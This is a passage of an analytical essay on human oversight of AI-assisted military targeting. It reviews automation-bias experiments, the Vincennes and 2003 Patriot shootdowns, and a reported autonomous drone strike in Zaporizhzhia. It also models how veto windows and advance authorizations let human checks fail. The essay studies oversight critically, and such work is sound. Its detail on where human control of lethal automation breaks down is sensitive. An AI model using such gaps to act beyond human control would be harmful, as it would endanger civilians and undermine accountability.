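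A second officer may be no more independent of the first than the machine is. In five of the six datasets in their companion paper, Berger and colleagues found that people's answers resembled one another more than they resembled the machine's. Two officers with the same training may both mistake irrigation pipes for launch tubes. Knowing that each officer and the software are 90% accurate doesn't show how often they make the same mistakes. Testers can measure that by giving all three the same cases with known answers and counting the cases that each pair gets wrong together.

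Keeping the judgments separate is also hard if the software chooses which videos the officer sees, because she can then guess that it flagged the vehicle in each one. In the table, the machine lists 585 vehicles (90 launchers and 495 others), and under the strict rule the officer needs to check only those. Mixing in an equal number of vehicles that the software did not flag would make her guess much less reliable, but it would also double the number of videos she has to review. With ten hours of staff time, each review would shrink from about a minute to about 30 seconds, so a commander might mix in fewer unflagged vehicles or find more reviewers.

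### Choosing an order for the time available

If a target will still be there tomorrow, there is little justification for showing officers the software's advice before they make their own judgment. Two officers can assess the target separately from the software, using different sources where possible, and any disagreement can be revisited after another drone pass. The strict rule's drawbacks are smallest here, because a launcher that is rejected today may be checked again before it leaves.

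Separate judgments are still feasible when there are a few minutes to decide. In the truck example, the officer and the software had both answered after 70 seconds. If a second officer starts only when they disagree, and needs the same time, the decision comes after 140 seconds. The weapon takes another 90 seconds, which leaves ten before the truck reaches the trees. If the second officer watches from the start, the answer is ready after 70 seconds, but every nomination occupies two people. A headquarters without a second officer can apply the strict rule, or have the officer judge first and forbid changing a "no" to a "yes" because of the label alone.

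The software could show some outputs before the officer's judgment and others after it. For example, it could show "people near the farmhouse" at once but withhold the word "launcher" until the officer has recorded a view. Withholding the nomination reduces the risk that the officer will anchor on it and kill the wrong people. The officer may still anchor on the warning and miss a valid target, but that is a less serious error. This works only if the warnings are reasonably accurate, because officers will learn to ignore them if they are often false.

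When the officer has less than about a minute for each review, showing her the software's advice first is likely to be faster than asking for her judgment first, as it was for the participants who worked against a timer. Showing the advice first is defensible if the staff have measured the software's false alarms under current conditions, found them rare, and treat an unanswered nomination as a refusal. If she has only ten seconds, she won't have time to examine the tubes whichever comes first, and the commander has to choose between letting the truck go and accepting that the machine has made the decision.

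## When the machine recommends and a person approves

Researchers have also tested people, including some soldiers and future officers, on simulated decisions to kill. The results seem to conflict, in large part because the experiments differed in what participants could check and what the researchers counted. In one experiment, participants usually changed their answer when a robot disagreed with them, even though the robot was guessing at random. In another, the software's labels had no measurable effect on trainee officers' decisions.

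### Cadets and civilians identifying aircraft

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. The cadets used the wings and tail of pictured aircraft to judge whether each one was friendly or hostile. They did five practice rounds with feedback and no time limit, then ten more with a limit of 10 or 7 seconds. In the first five timed rounds, the picture showed enough to determine the answer. The pictures in the other five were harder to judge, and some completely hid one of the three identifying features.

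Most rounds used a judgment-first arrangement, in which the cadet answered, received advice, and could then keep or change the answer. The advice came from either an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst", which the researchers described as either extensively tested or still in testing. They decided at random whether the advice was right.

The comparison group was 702 members of the public from nine countries, all aged 25 or under with some university education. They had done the same task in 2022 as part of a larger study by Horowitz and Kahn (2023).

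The main result is that cadets followed the machine's wrong advice in 3.9% of trials and the public did so in 9.0%. Kahn and colleagues also report "algorithm aversion", which here means failing to follow correct advice, in 44.4% of the cadets' trials and 45.1% of the public's. All four figures come from the easier rounds.

### Checking the denominators

The paper says it selected trials in which the machine contradicted the participant, but the counts don't fit. The 236 cadets did 1,180 easier rounds, and the machine gave advice in about 44% of all rounds, which implies roughly 519 easier trials with advice. The paper's denominator is 516. The same calculation for the public gives about 1,580, and the paper's denominator is 1,592. The denominators therefore seem to include every easier trial with machine advice, even when the advice was right or matched the participant's answer.

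The rates of 3.9% and 9.0% understate automation bias because they include trials in which the advice was right. If half of the advice was wrong, as random assignment implies, the cadets followed wrong advice in 20 of about 258 trials (8%) and the public in 143 of about 796 (18%). The paper's analysis of 870 trials with wrong advice gives nearly the same rates after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores, and knowledge of and attitudes to AI: 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public. These are the better figures to cite, and the cadets still made this mistake less than half as often as the public.

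The aversion figure has a worse problem. The cadets' 44.4% corresponds to 229 trials, and the machine was right in only about 258. Taken literally, this means they rejected 89% of its correct advice, which is hard to believe. The count probably includes trials in which cadets had already given the right answer, agreed with the machine and had nothing to change. If so, the study provides almost no evidence about algorithm aversion, and its finding that aversion was far more common than automation bias may simply result from how the trials were counted.

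The two groups also differed in skill. In the practice rounds, the cadets were right 77% of the time and the public 52%, which is close to chance with two possible answers. People who are guessing have little reason to stick with their answer. The gap remains after adjusting for practice scores, but five practice rounds are a crude measure of ability.

Kahn and colleagues suggest that West Point's training explains the difference, but acknowledge that they can't prove it. The cadets also all attended an American academy, whereas the public sample came from nine countries. The cadets volunteered from a single course, in which 45% of those invited took part, and they did the test three years after the public sample, when AI tools were much more familiar.

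Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as well tested, but whether it was a human or a machine made little difference. Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign of well-calibrated trust. However, the advice was no more likely to be right when the adviser was described that way, so the cadets were responding to a claim about testing rather than to performance. If an army wrongly tells its officers that a system is well tested, they will probably follow more of its mistakes.

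### Israeli personnel and a replica targeting system

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), published online in July in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, came closer to real targeting work. The researchers replicated a decision-support system that a military has used for targeting and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. The abstract, reprinted in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports "strong evidence of algorithmic aversion", especially when a strike would cause heavy collateral damage.

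Shereshevsky, who ran the study with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, writes that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from software. The gap disappeared when participants received more detailed information. The team found no evidence of automation bias, though he cautions that this is a single study with clear limitations.

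The result is good evidence that soldiers don't automatically defer to a computer, but weaker evidence that they judge its nominations well. Suppose participants approved 90% of the strikes people proposed and 80% of those software proposed. They would have shown a preference for people, but they might still have approved far too many bad strikes from both. The preference is a mistake only if the software's nominations are as reliable as the analysts'. Neither the abstract nor Shereshevsky's account says how large the preference was.

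The gap may have closed because fuller information led people to approve more of the software's nominations, which would be an improvement only where the nominations were sound.

The finding and the disputed accounts of twenty-second reviews in Gaza could both be true, though they seem to conflict. In an experiment, no superior is counting targets, and participants know that researchers will look at their answers.

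Participants apparently saw the proposed strike before deciding whether to approve it, which would mean the advice came first. Neither account states whether they recorded their own view before seeing it.

### A robot that answered at random

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports much more deference. In the first experiment, 135 people played drone operators. In each of 12 rounds, they saw eight images one after another, each shown for about two-thirds of a second with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to say which symbol it had carried.

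A humanoid robot, either in the room or on a screen, then agreed or disagreed with their answer. The participants didn't know that its responses were random. They answered again and chose whether to fire a missile. The researchers had reminded them that mistakes could kill children, and the robot had told them that it could be wrong and that the decision was theirs.

When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their identification 58.3% of the time and their decision about whether to kill 61.9% of the time. Their first answers were right in 72.1% of rounds, but when the robot disagreed, only 53.8% of their final answers were right. Since it disagreed in half of the rounds, its random advice lowered their overall accuracy by about nine percentage points.

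Participants were more likely to reverse a wrong answer than a right one, so they weren't following the machine blindly. If they had reversed both equally often, their accuracy after a disagreement would have fallen to about 46%. Those who kept their answers had initially been more confident (66 on a scale of 100) than those who changed them (49). Participants were also less willing to change "civilians" to "enemies" than "enemies" to "civilians". In a second experiment with on-screen robots, participants again reversed most of their answers when the robot disagreed, and they trusted the most humanlike robot slightly more than the least humanlike one.

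Holbrook and colleagues call this overtrust, which is fair because the robot's answers had no basis. But it isn't quite automation bias, because the symbol had gone by the time the robot answered, and participants could compare its answer only with a doubtful memory. They also never learned whether they or the robot had been right. The officer watching the truck can look at the tubes again unless the truck has driven under the trees, in which case she is in much the same position as these participants.

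This was another judgment-first design, and recording an answer first did not stop people from abandoning it.

### Trainee officers who ignored the labels

*The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts* (Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, 2026) describes two rounds of a shoot/no-shoot test from 2024. Trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy played a gunner covering a reconnaissance team from 500 metres away. Each watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds in which a person appeared with a rifle, a handgun, a camera or a phone. They were to shoot only if they positively identified hostile intent.

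Some clips had labels like those that object-recognition software produces, and others had none. Some of the labels were correct and some were wrong. The labels were on screen while the trainees watched, so the advice came before the trainees decided, although a label only described what was in view and didn't recommend shooting.

The labels made no significant difference to the 54 trainees in the first round. The researchers suspected that the clips had been too clear for anyone to need help, so they darkened and blurred them for 27 new trainees. They again found no significant effect.

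| Share of correct decisions | Correct label | No label | Wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear clips (54 trainees) | 78.6% | 78.2% | 75.9% |
| Blurred clips (27 trainees) | 69.4% | 66.7% | 72.2% |

(The report attributes these percentages to one of its two sets of clips, but they average out to its results for both sets together.)

The blurred round was too small to rule out a meaningful effect. Twenty-seven people made 12 decisions each, which gives about 108 decisions for each kind of label, so a difference of ten points could easily be due to chance.

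*Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?* (Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues) offers two explanations for the result. The briefing had warned trainees that labels could be wrong, and people tend to trust their own eyes over second-hand information. Many trainees also said they stopped trusting the labels after the first mistake they noticed. Dietvorst and colleagues had found that people respond to a fallible formula in the same way.

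Trusting their own eyes led the trainees to make many mistakes in one set of clips, in which the harmless object was an oddly shaped camera. Using a statistical model, the researchers estimated that in the clear clips with a wrong label, trainees made the right decision about 94% of the time when a person in military clothing held a rifle, but only 32% of the time when that person held the camera. This means they would have shot about two-thirds of the people holding the camera. Correct labels did not measurably help.

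The report nevertheless concludes that the trainees hesitated to shoot. It gives their accuracy in the clear clips as 96.1% when they should have held fire and 68.9% when they should have shot. Those figures are inconsistent with the camera result and with the overall accuracy of 77.6%. They fit both if they instead mean that 96.1% of the trainees' decisions to hold fire were right and 68.9% of their decisions to shoot were right. In that case, if half of the people in the clips were harmless, the trainees shot about 42% of the harmless people in the clear clips and 53% in the blurred ones, which suggests they were quick to shoot rather than hesitant.

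Correct labels could have saved many of the people with cameras. But the study design made wrong labels as common as correct ones, so the trainees had no good reason to trust the labels.

### Why the results differ

| Study | Order | Could participants check the advice? | Effect of the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kahn and colleagues | Judgment first | Yes, in the easier rounds | Wrong advice changed about 8% of cadets' answers and 18% of the public's |
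| *Black Box Warfare* | Apparently advice first | More so with fuller information | Participants approved fewer strikes proposed by software, until they received more detail |
| Holbrook and colleagues | Judgment first | No, only against memory | Participants reversed 58% of the answers that the robot disputed |
| Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues | Advice first, on screen with the video | Yes, with more difficulty in the blurred clips | No significant effect |

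The order of human and machine judgments doesn't explain this pattern on its own. The strongest deference appeared in a judgment-first experiment, and none appeared in the advice-first test in Australia. But these tasks differ in many other ways, so order could still matter within each of them, as it did when Agudo and colleagues varied it within a single task. Systems in use generally show their output first. Maven draws its boxes before an analyst has looked, and in an illustrative scenario in IAPS's *AI Decision Support Systems*, analysts receive a ranked target list with confidence levels before they choose anything. The 8.3% for West Point is therefore probably lower than it would have been if the same cadets had seen the machine's answer from the start.

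Difficulty explains more, as people changed their answers more often when they had less to check the advice against. Across all rounds with advice, including the hard ones, the cadets changed 14% of their answers and the public 23%. In the easier rounds with machine advice, the rates were about 10% and 14%, calculated from the counts. Random advice contradicts a person about half the time, so over all rounds the cadets changed their answers after roughly 28% of contradictions and the public after 46%. The rate was 58% in the experiment by Holbrook and colleagues, where participants had nothing left to look at.

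*Expertise* probably helps for the same reason, since a person who can recognize a wing shape can check the machine's answer against their own. Confidence is a poor substitute for expertise, as the Australian trainees were overwhelmingly sure of their decisions even when they were wrong.

People seem warier of a machine's recommendation to kill when the stakes are higher. The Israeli participants showed more aversion when they expected heavy collateral damage, and the drone operators were slower to change an identification from civilian to enemy. But in real operations, software may also supply the estimate of civilian harm. If that estimate is too low, the approver sees less reason to be wary.

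The quality of the machine also limits what these experiments can show. In the three with known right answers, its advice was right about half the time, no better than chance, so the participants who ignored it most did best. None of the experiments tested people who had watched a system be right for months, as officers using a good targeting system would. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people make more automation-bias errors when automation is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies.

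### The *Vincennes*, 1988

On July 3, 1988, the US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, and its crew mistook the airliner for an attacking F-14 fighter. The ship fired about seven minutes after the airliner took off.

Kahn and colleagues present the USS Vincennes's 1988 shooting down of Iran Air Flight 655 as a case of algorithm aversion, in which the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified a civilian airliner and the crew, under extreme stress, rejected its output. The US Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, supports only part of that account. The recorded data showed an aircraft climbing steadily in a commercial air corridor and transmitting a civilian transponder code, while crew members told the captain, Will Rogers, that it was descending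 towards the ship. Fogarty concluded that Aegis had worked as designed and that stress and expectation had probably led the crew to distort its data.

As Fogarty noted in his report, Aegis could not identify types of aircraft. It supplied measurements such as altitude and speed, which people had to interpret. The crew therefore had no machine identification of an airliner to overrule. They misread or misreported accurate data, and the captain acted on what they told him.

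The equipment made this easier. The large screens in the control room did not show altitude, so operators had to read it from small numerical displays. One operator had also picked up a military transponder code, probably from another aircraft, because he had left his equipment pointed at the airport. Some later analysts add that the system had given the airliner a new track number and assigned its old one to a distant US aircraft that was descending. Anyone who entered the old number would have seen a falling altitude. If that happened, the operator correctly reported what was on his display, and the error came from how the system reassigned track numbers.

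Other parts of the story remain disputed. David Carlson, who commanded the nearby frigate *Sides* and hadn't considered the aircraft a threat, publicly criticized the *Vincennes*'s conduct as too aggressive. Iran denied that the shootdown was an honest mistake and took the United States to the International Court of Justice. The two governments settled in 1996, and the United States paid compensation.

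The case shows that accurate machine data can't prevent a mistake unless it reaches the person deciding in a form they can read in time. Aegis acting alone might still have shot down the airliner, because it had no way to tell an airliner from a fighter.

### How much an approver adds

None of the experiments measured how far an approver improves a list of real nominations, but the improvement depends on the list's initial accuracy and on the shares of wrong and correct nominations the approver rejects. Suppose software nominates 1,000 targets, of which 900 are correct and 100 are wrong. If an approver rejects 20% of the wrong ones and, by mistake, 5% of the correct ones, she stops 20 wrong strikes and 45 valid ones. Of the 935 targets she approves, 855 are correct, so accuracy rises from 90% to 91.4%.

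Her review has therefore raised the share of correct strikes by only 1.4 percentage points, but it stopped 20 strikes that would have hit the wrong target. The other 80 still go ahead with her approval.

| Approver | Wrong nominations rejected | Right nominations rejected | Strikes approved | Wrong strikes | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0% | 0% | 1,000 | 100 | 90% |
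| The example | 20% | 5% | 935 | 80 | 91.4% |
| Rejects at random | 20% | 20% | 800 | 80 | 90% |
| Suspicious of everything | 80% | 40% | 560 | 20 | 96.4% |
| Skilled | 80% | 5% | 875 | 20 | 97.7% |

The approver who rejects at random turns down 200 nominations, compared with 65 in the example, but does not make the list more accurate. She prevents 20 wrong strikes, but a commander could get the same result by discarding every fifth nomination unread. The suspicious approver prevents as many wrong strikes as the skilled one but rejects 315 more valid targets. That loss may be acceptable where mistakes kill civilians and the targets can wait.

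A short formula covers all of these cases. Let *a* be the share of right nominations that she rejects and *b* the share of wrong ones. Then

odds of a correct strike after review = odds before review × (1 − a)/(1 − b)

In the example, the odds before review are 900 to 100, or 9. Multiplying by 0.95/0.80 gives odds of about 10.7, which correspond to the 91.4%. If *a* and *b* are equal, review doesn't change the odds. To bring the list from 90% to 99% correct while rejecting only 5% of the right nominations, she would have to catch 91% of the wrong ones.

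The same approver improves a poor list much less, and her modest skill can't make up for a badly chosen threshold. At the threshold of 0.7 in the earlier example, only 20% of the software's nominations were launchers. After her review, about 23% of the approved strikes would be on launchers.

The 8% figure from the West Point study would understate *b*, the share of wrong nominations that officers like these cadets would approve, because it counts only people who changed a right answer to a wrong one. It leaves out cadets who had already made the same mistake as the machine, and an approver who makes the same mistake also approves the strike. The cadets misidentified 23% of the aircraft during practice. If they did no better in the timed rounds, they would have ended up agreeing with about 31% of the machine's wrong answers, mostly because they had already made the same mistake themselves.

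## When the machine decides, subject to a veto or to limits set in advance

An approver who is good at spotting wrong nominations may stop far fewer of them if the machine doesn't wait for her answer. Under an advance authorization, she may never see them.

### Why silence becomes consent

If the officer sends no veto within the sixty seconds, she may have watched the video and agreed. She may also have still been deciding, pressed the button a second too late, or pressed it in time while the enemy was jamming the radio link. In all these cases the software receives no veto in time, so it attacks. A recommender would have held fire in all of them, even if she agreed, because she hadn't yet said so.

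The choice between approval and veto therefore determines which mistake an overloaded officer will make. It also affects what investigators can learn afterwards, because they can't tell from a log with no veto whether anyone looked at the notice. Requiring the officer to press a key to show she has seen it would help. If the weapon also holds fire until she presses the key, the arrangement is again close to requiring her approval.

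Aviation researchers call it "management by consent" when software waits for a person's approval and "management by exception" when it acts unless a person vetoes the action. Ruff, Narayanan and Draper (2002) compared the two in *Human Interaction with Levels of Automation and Decision-Aid Fidelity*. Twelve people searched for targets with one, two or four simulated drones, using manual control and both kinds of automation. The software was always right for one group and right 95% of the time for the other, and participants were not told which software they had. Management by consent had some clear performance advantages over both manual control and management by exception. Ratings of workload and trust were less consistent and depended on the number of drones and the software's reliability. The experiment is small and old, so it is only weak evidence for preferring consent.

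Olson and Sarter (2000) surveyed airline pilots for *Automation Management Strategies*. The pilots generally preferred management by consent, in which automation acts only with their approval. They were more willing to accept management by exception, in which it acts unless they object, when they were busy, short of time or doing a less critical task. The survey can't show which arrangement works better, but it suggests that people are most tempted to give up approval when they are busiest, which is also when their failure to object is poor evidence that they agree.

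### How long the window has to be

A veto works only if the officer can notice the alert, understand it and stop the attack before time runs out. Suppose this takes her 12 seconds at the median, and that her times follow a lognormal distribution with a spread of 0.5. In such a distribution, half of her responses take less than 12 seconds, but some take much longer. The share of intended vetoes that arrive within a window of *w* seconds is

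Φ(ln(*w*/12)/0.5)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For 15 seconds, that is Φ(0.446), or 67%.

| Window | Intended vetoes that arrive in time |
|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 4% |
| 10 seconds | 36% |
| 15 seconds | 67% |
| 20 seconds | 85% |
| 30 seconds | 97% |

If a designer times some officers, finds that they typically need 12 seconds to veto, and allows 15 to be safe, a third of the vetoes will come too late. The designer would have to allow about 38 seconds to catch 99% of them.

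The skilled approver from the earlier example rejected 80 of 100 wrong nominations and 45 of 900 right ones, so 20 wrong strikes and 855 valid ones went ahead. If she instead has to veto strikes within 15 seconds and judges just as well, some of her vetoes, both correct and mistaken, arrive too late. About 46 wrong strikes then go ahead, an increase of 26, along with 870 valid ones, an increase of 15.

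These figures assume that she is free when the alert appears. If she is busy for the whole window in a quarter of cases, the share of vetoes that arrive in time falls from 67% to 50%. If two alerts arrive together and she handles them one at a time, she typically has three seconds left for the second, which is almost never enough.

Americans for Responsible Innovation, a US advocacy group, wants Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous lethal attack. Commanders could waive the rule, and it would not cover time-critical defensive systems. With the invented response times above, one veto in 25 would arrive within five seconds. The proposal makes more sense for an officer who has already been watching the target and only has to press the button. If her median response time is three seconds, with the same spread, five seconds is enough 85% of the time.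 But the group warns that human supervision collapses under realistic conditions, and following a single target from the start is unusually favorable. A legislator could instead require developers to measure how long operators take to stop an attack during realistic work, and set the window from the slow end of those times.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The US Army's Patriot system fires interceptors at incoming missiles and aircraft, and under some settings it can do so without a person ordering each shot. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries destroyed two allied aircraft and killed the three people in them. In a third incident, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, a US aircraft fired on a Patriot battery after mistaking it for an enemy one.

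The first aircraft was a British Tornado returning to Kuwait from Iraq early on March 23, local time. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarizes the British inquiry. The battery's computer identified hostile missiles by their flight profile and other characteristics, including whether they answered an electronic identification signal. As the Tornado began its descent, it met the criteria for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The crew's screen showed the symbol for such a missile, heading directly at them. They had about a minute to decide what to do. They sent the identification signal, got no answer, and fired.

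The battery's crew knew little beyond what the computer had concluded. Some of their communications equipment had not yet arrived from the United States, so they could reach headquarters only through a radio relay at another battery nearby, and they lacked the wider picture of aircraft in the area. The inquiry describes the battery as operating "autonomously", meaning that it was cut off from headquarters, not that the weapon fired itself. The battery could send the encrypted identification signal, but the Tornado's equipment had a fault, probably a power loss that the aircraft's crew could not see. The battery also lacked the codes for a simpler signal that all coalition aircraft used.

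A person decided to fire at the Tornado, so strictly speaking this was not a veto arrangement. The crew could have waited before approving the shot, but the Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The inquiry found that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

On April 2, Patriot missiles hit a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports Central Command's finding that operators at two batteries and a command center had all mistaken the jet for an Iraqi missile. This is a real-world example of shared errors.

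Accounts differ on how the missiles were fired. The AI Incident Database, which reproduces the Post's article, lists the case under a heading that refers to "approval to fire". Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, writes in his book *Army of None* (2018) that headquarters only told a battery to ready its launchers, but the battery was set to fire automatically, so the missiles launched at once. If he is right, the order to prepare had the effect of approving the launch. *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, a reworked copy of an NBC News report, adds that soldiers had violated launch procedures, but gives no details. The Defense Science Board's public summary describes Patriot's operating protocol as "largely automatic" without giving either battery's setting, and the full report is classified.

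Central Command and the British inquiry also disagreed about what caused the Tornado's loss. Central Command blamed the aircraft's identification equipment and concluded that the battery's crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within their rules, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British inquiry accepted that the crew had followed their rules and that the equipment had failed, but listed the equipment failure as only one of eight contributory factors. Five of the eight concerned how the Army had programmed, trained, connected or instructed the battery. In particular, the computer's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from around the world and were far too broad for the threat from Iraq.

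Other sources emphasize different causes of the shootdowns. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), Patriot officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years and had lost some of the skills needed to keep track of aircraft. *Machine Failing* (2024) cites the shootdowns as evidence that flaws in how armed forces buy and develop software contribute to accidents. These explanations are reasonably compatible, since developers wrote the broad criteria and training made crews less likely to question the result.

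All this was more dangerous because real missiles were rare. The Defense Science Board counted nine engagements of ballistic missiles in 30 days, during which coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. Even if the software had misclassified only one sortie in 10,000 as a missile, it would have issued about four false missile warnings along with the nine correct ones, so nearly a third of its warnings would have been false.

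Afterwards, the British recommended that every aircraft test its identification signal with a controller after take-off, and that the Tornado's cockpit warn of every kind of failure. They were making these changes by May 2004. The Defense Science Board advised the Army to change the software, displays and training to give operators more control, and to set up safe return corridors for aircraft. But it judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. The batteries had engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and none had caused damage or loss of life. The board thought the automatic design was suitable for a heavy missile attack but poorly suited to airspace crowded with friendly aircraft.

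### What the commander knows at six o'clock

With advance authorization, there may be no operator who could be given more control. The commander set only the target type, the area and the duration. He could learn beforehand what the launcher looks like, who normally uses the road and how the software performed in tests, but not which vehicles the software would attack or what would be near them when it did. Outlook India notes that the weapon may misidentify a vehicle, civilians may enter the area, or a person's status may change before the strike.

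The commander could estimate the number of mistakes, though. In the earlier example of 10,000 vehicles a day, the software listed 60 launchers and 40 other vehicles at a threshold of 0.9. If traffic is steady and the software attacks everything it lists, it will attack about 15 launchers and ten other vehicles in six hours. The commander has accepted those ten mistakes whether or not he calculated the number. He can limit them by capping the number of attacks. With a cap of three, he should expect one or two attacks to hit the wrong vehicle, and after the third, somebody has to look at the results before allowing more.

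His information about civilians also goes out of date. Suppose the area around the road is empty when he checks at six, and civilians enter it at random times, on average once every four hours. The chance that anyone has entered within *t* hours of the check is 1 − e^(−*t*/4). The last column of the table gives the chance that someone is there at the end of those *t* hours, if visits vary widely in length but last an hour on average.

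| Time since the check | At least one entry | Someone there now |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 12% | 9% |
| 1 hour | 22% | 15% |
| 2 hours | 39% | 19% |
| 4 hours | 63% | 22% |
| 6 hours | 78% | 22% |

The middle column applies if a family has taken shelter in the farmhouse and means to stay. For people who come and go, the risk levels off at 22%, the same as if nobody had ever checked. By the time the software attacks at ten, the commander's observation that the area was empty at six is almost useless.

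The risk depends on the size of the area as much as on the time. If civilians are spread evenly, twice the length of road brings twice as many entries, so authorizing half the road for twice as long carries the same risk. To keep the chance of any entry below 5%, the authorization would have to end after 12 minutes, or someone would have to recheck the area every 12 minutes. Rechecking every half-hour would take less work than approving every target and would keep the chance of an unseen entry at or below 12% at any time.

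Real arrivals aren't random, which can help the commander. If he knows that farmers come to the fields at seven, he can end the authorization before then. But fighting can send people down roads they don't normally use, and a rate based on last month's traffic won't predict that.

### The drone strike in Zaporizhzhia

In the July 2026 drone strike in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine, people reportedly chose a gas station and software chose what to hit there, which is roughly an advance authorization. The New York Times investigation that reported this, *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (Kramer, 2026), describes a Molniya, a small Russian drone that resembles a model aeroplane. The drone crashed into a wall on its way to the station, and the explosion killed a 19-year-old student and two men.

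According to the evidence in Meduza's *NYT* (2026), the drones that struck the city had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator. The one that killed the three people was flying in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting radio signals. Investigators found small Nvidia computers inside the drones. Ukrainian officials said the computer used in the attack was unencrypted, so experts could see stored images of the terrain, which helped the drone stay on course, and code that showed what kinds of target it had learned to recognize.

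Nvidia confirmed that the computers in the Times's photographs were its own. The evidence that the drone chose its own target is weaker. Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* points out that a drone without an antenna might simply be following a programmed route, so the claim depends mainly on the code, which only Ukrainian experts are known to have examined.

It is also unclear how much of the evidence comes from the drone that killed people. The reporters saw two other drones, which had failed to explode. Meduza notes that the article does not show the wreckage of the fatal drone, and The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* reports that the computers came from other drones. The fatal drone never reached the station, so the claim that it chose the propane tanks is inferred from what it was trained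 to look for.

Kateryna Bondar of CSIS told the Times that this would be the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system killing civilians. Drones that picked their own targets may have killed people earlier. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) describes an unconfirmed report that Ukrainian drones killed Russian soldiers without human oversight in a test around mid-2024.

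If the investigators are right, people chose to send explosives to a gas station in a city, and software then chose the propane tanks there as the target. Local officials say Russia has been aiming these drones at fuel pumps and propane tanks as well as recruitment centers. The software apparently didn't cause these deaths by mistaking one object for another, since the drone hit a wall on the way. A pilot might have avoided the wall, or turned away on seeing people, but would still have been flying towards a target that someone had picked beforehand. Better recognition software would have helped the drone hit the tanks. The people who chose the gas station made the main mistake, or committed the main wrong, before the drone took off.

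### The case for deciding upstream

In an essay for West Point's Modern War Institute, Michael Santoro, a management professor at Santa Clara University, argues that last-minute human overrides are the least reliable way to correct a military system, because people have to make them quickly, with little information, and often can't undo them. He wants people to exercise most of their judgment earlier, when they design the system and set its limits.

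Santoro gives the example of a drone that sees a white van after intelligence has linked a threat to one. An operator might look at how the van moves, when it appears and how close it is to known threats. He argues that if these clues are systematic enough to guide a person, engineers can in principle build them into a model. If they aren't, the operator is relying on an intuition that stress and fatigue may have shaped. In either case, somebody has to decide how many civilian vans to risk for each real threat stopped. He thinks military and political leaders should decide this in advance, so that it doesn't vary with who is on duty.

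Critics object that combat is too varied for anyone to plan like this. Santoro replies that if a situation is too new for a model trained on a great deal of operational data, one exhausted person with a few seconds is unlikely to handle it either. He would keep people in operations, but have them watch how the whole system is performing and step in when its behaviour drifts, instead of second-guessing each attack. He would hold designers, buyers and senior leaders responsible as well as operators, with penalties that distinguish honest mistakes from negligence and deliberate wrongdoing.

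Much of this is persuasive. An officer trying to clear a queue shouldn't set the threshold for listing vehicles. The veto calculations also show how badly a late override can perform even when the person's judgment is excellent.

The main objection is that the people who set the limits in advance cannot see the scene. Santoro acknowledges that his argument is strongest against an operator who has no more information than the system. But the officer watching the truck may know when the valley's irrigation season is, or see a child run out of the farmhouse.

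His reply about new situations also leaves out the option of holding fire. A person who can't tell what she is looking at can refuse to attack, so she doesn't have to be better than the model at identifying it. Designers can program software to hold fire when it is unsure, which would answer much of this objection, but the software would have to detect when its judgments are unreliable. Americans for Responsible Innovation warn that trained models can give confident wrong answers in conditions unlike their training data, and that neither operators nor current systems reliably catch this in real time. That is a reason not to rely on the officer either, but if the weapon needs her approval, it at least won't attack the truck when she fails to answer.

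The Tornado case can be used to support either side. Santoro could point out that the decisive error was in the criteria, which were set long before a crew had one minute to act on them. His critics could answer that these criteria were themselves upstream judgment, and that the people who wrote them for every anti-radiation missile in the world could not foresee a British jet with a faulty transponder descending into Kuwait. The error was probably best corrected at a level between those people and the crew, by a headquarters that knew both the Iraqi threat and the routes of friendly aircraft. Limits set upstream need someone near the fighting who can tighten them from day to day.

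Monitoring the whole system has a limitation that Santoro doesn't discuss. Suppose a weapon normally attacks the wrong target once in 50 times, and new camouflage raises this to once in ten. Over 20 attacks, the expected number of mistakes rises from 0.4 to two. Two mistakes would reasonably alarm a monitor, but only after both have happened and the monitor has learned what each attack actually hit, which may take days. Monitoring is still worthwhile because it can prevent similar mistakes in later attacks, but it can't replace checking an individual target before the weapon attacks it.

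Commanders can set the threshold, the area and a maximum number of attacks in advance, and still require human approval when the attack can wait.

### When nothing else is fast enough

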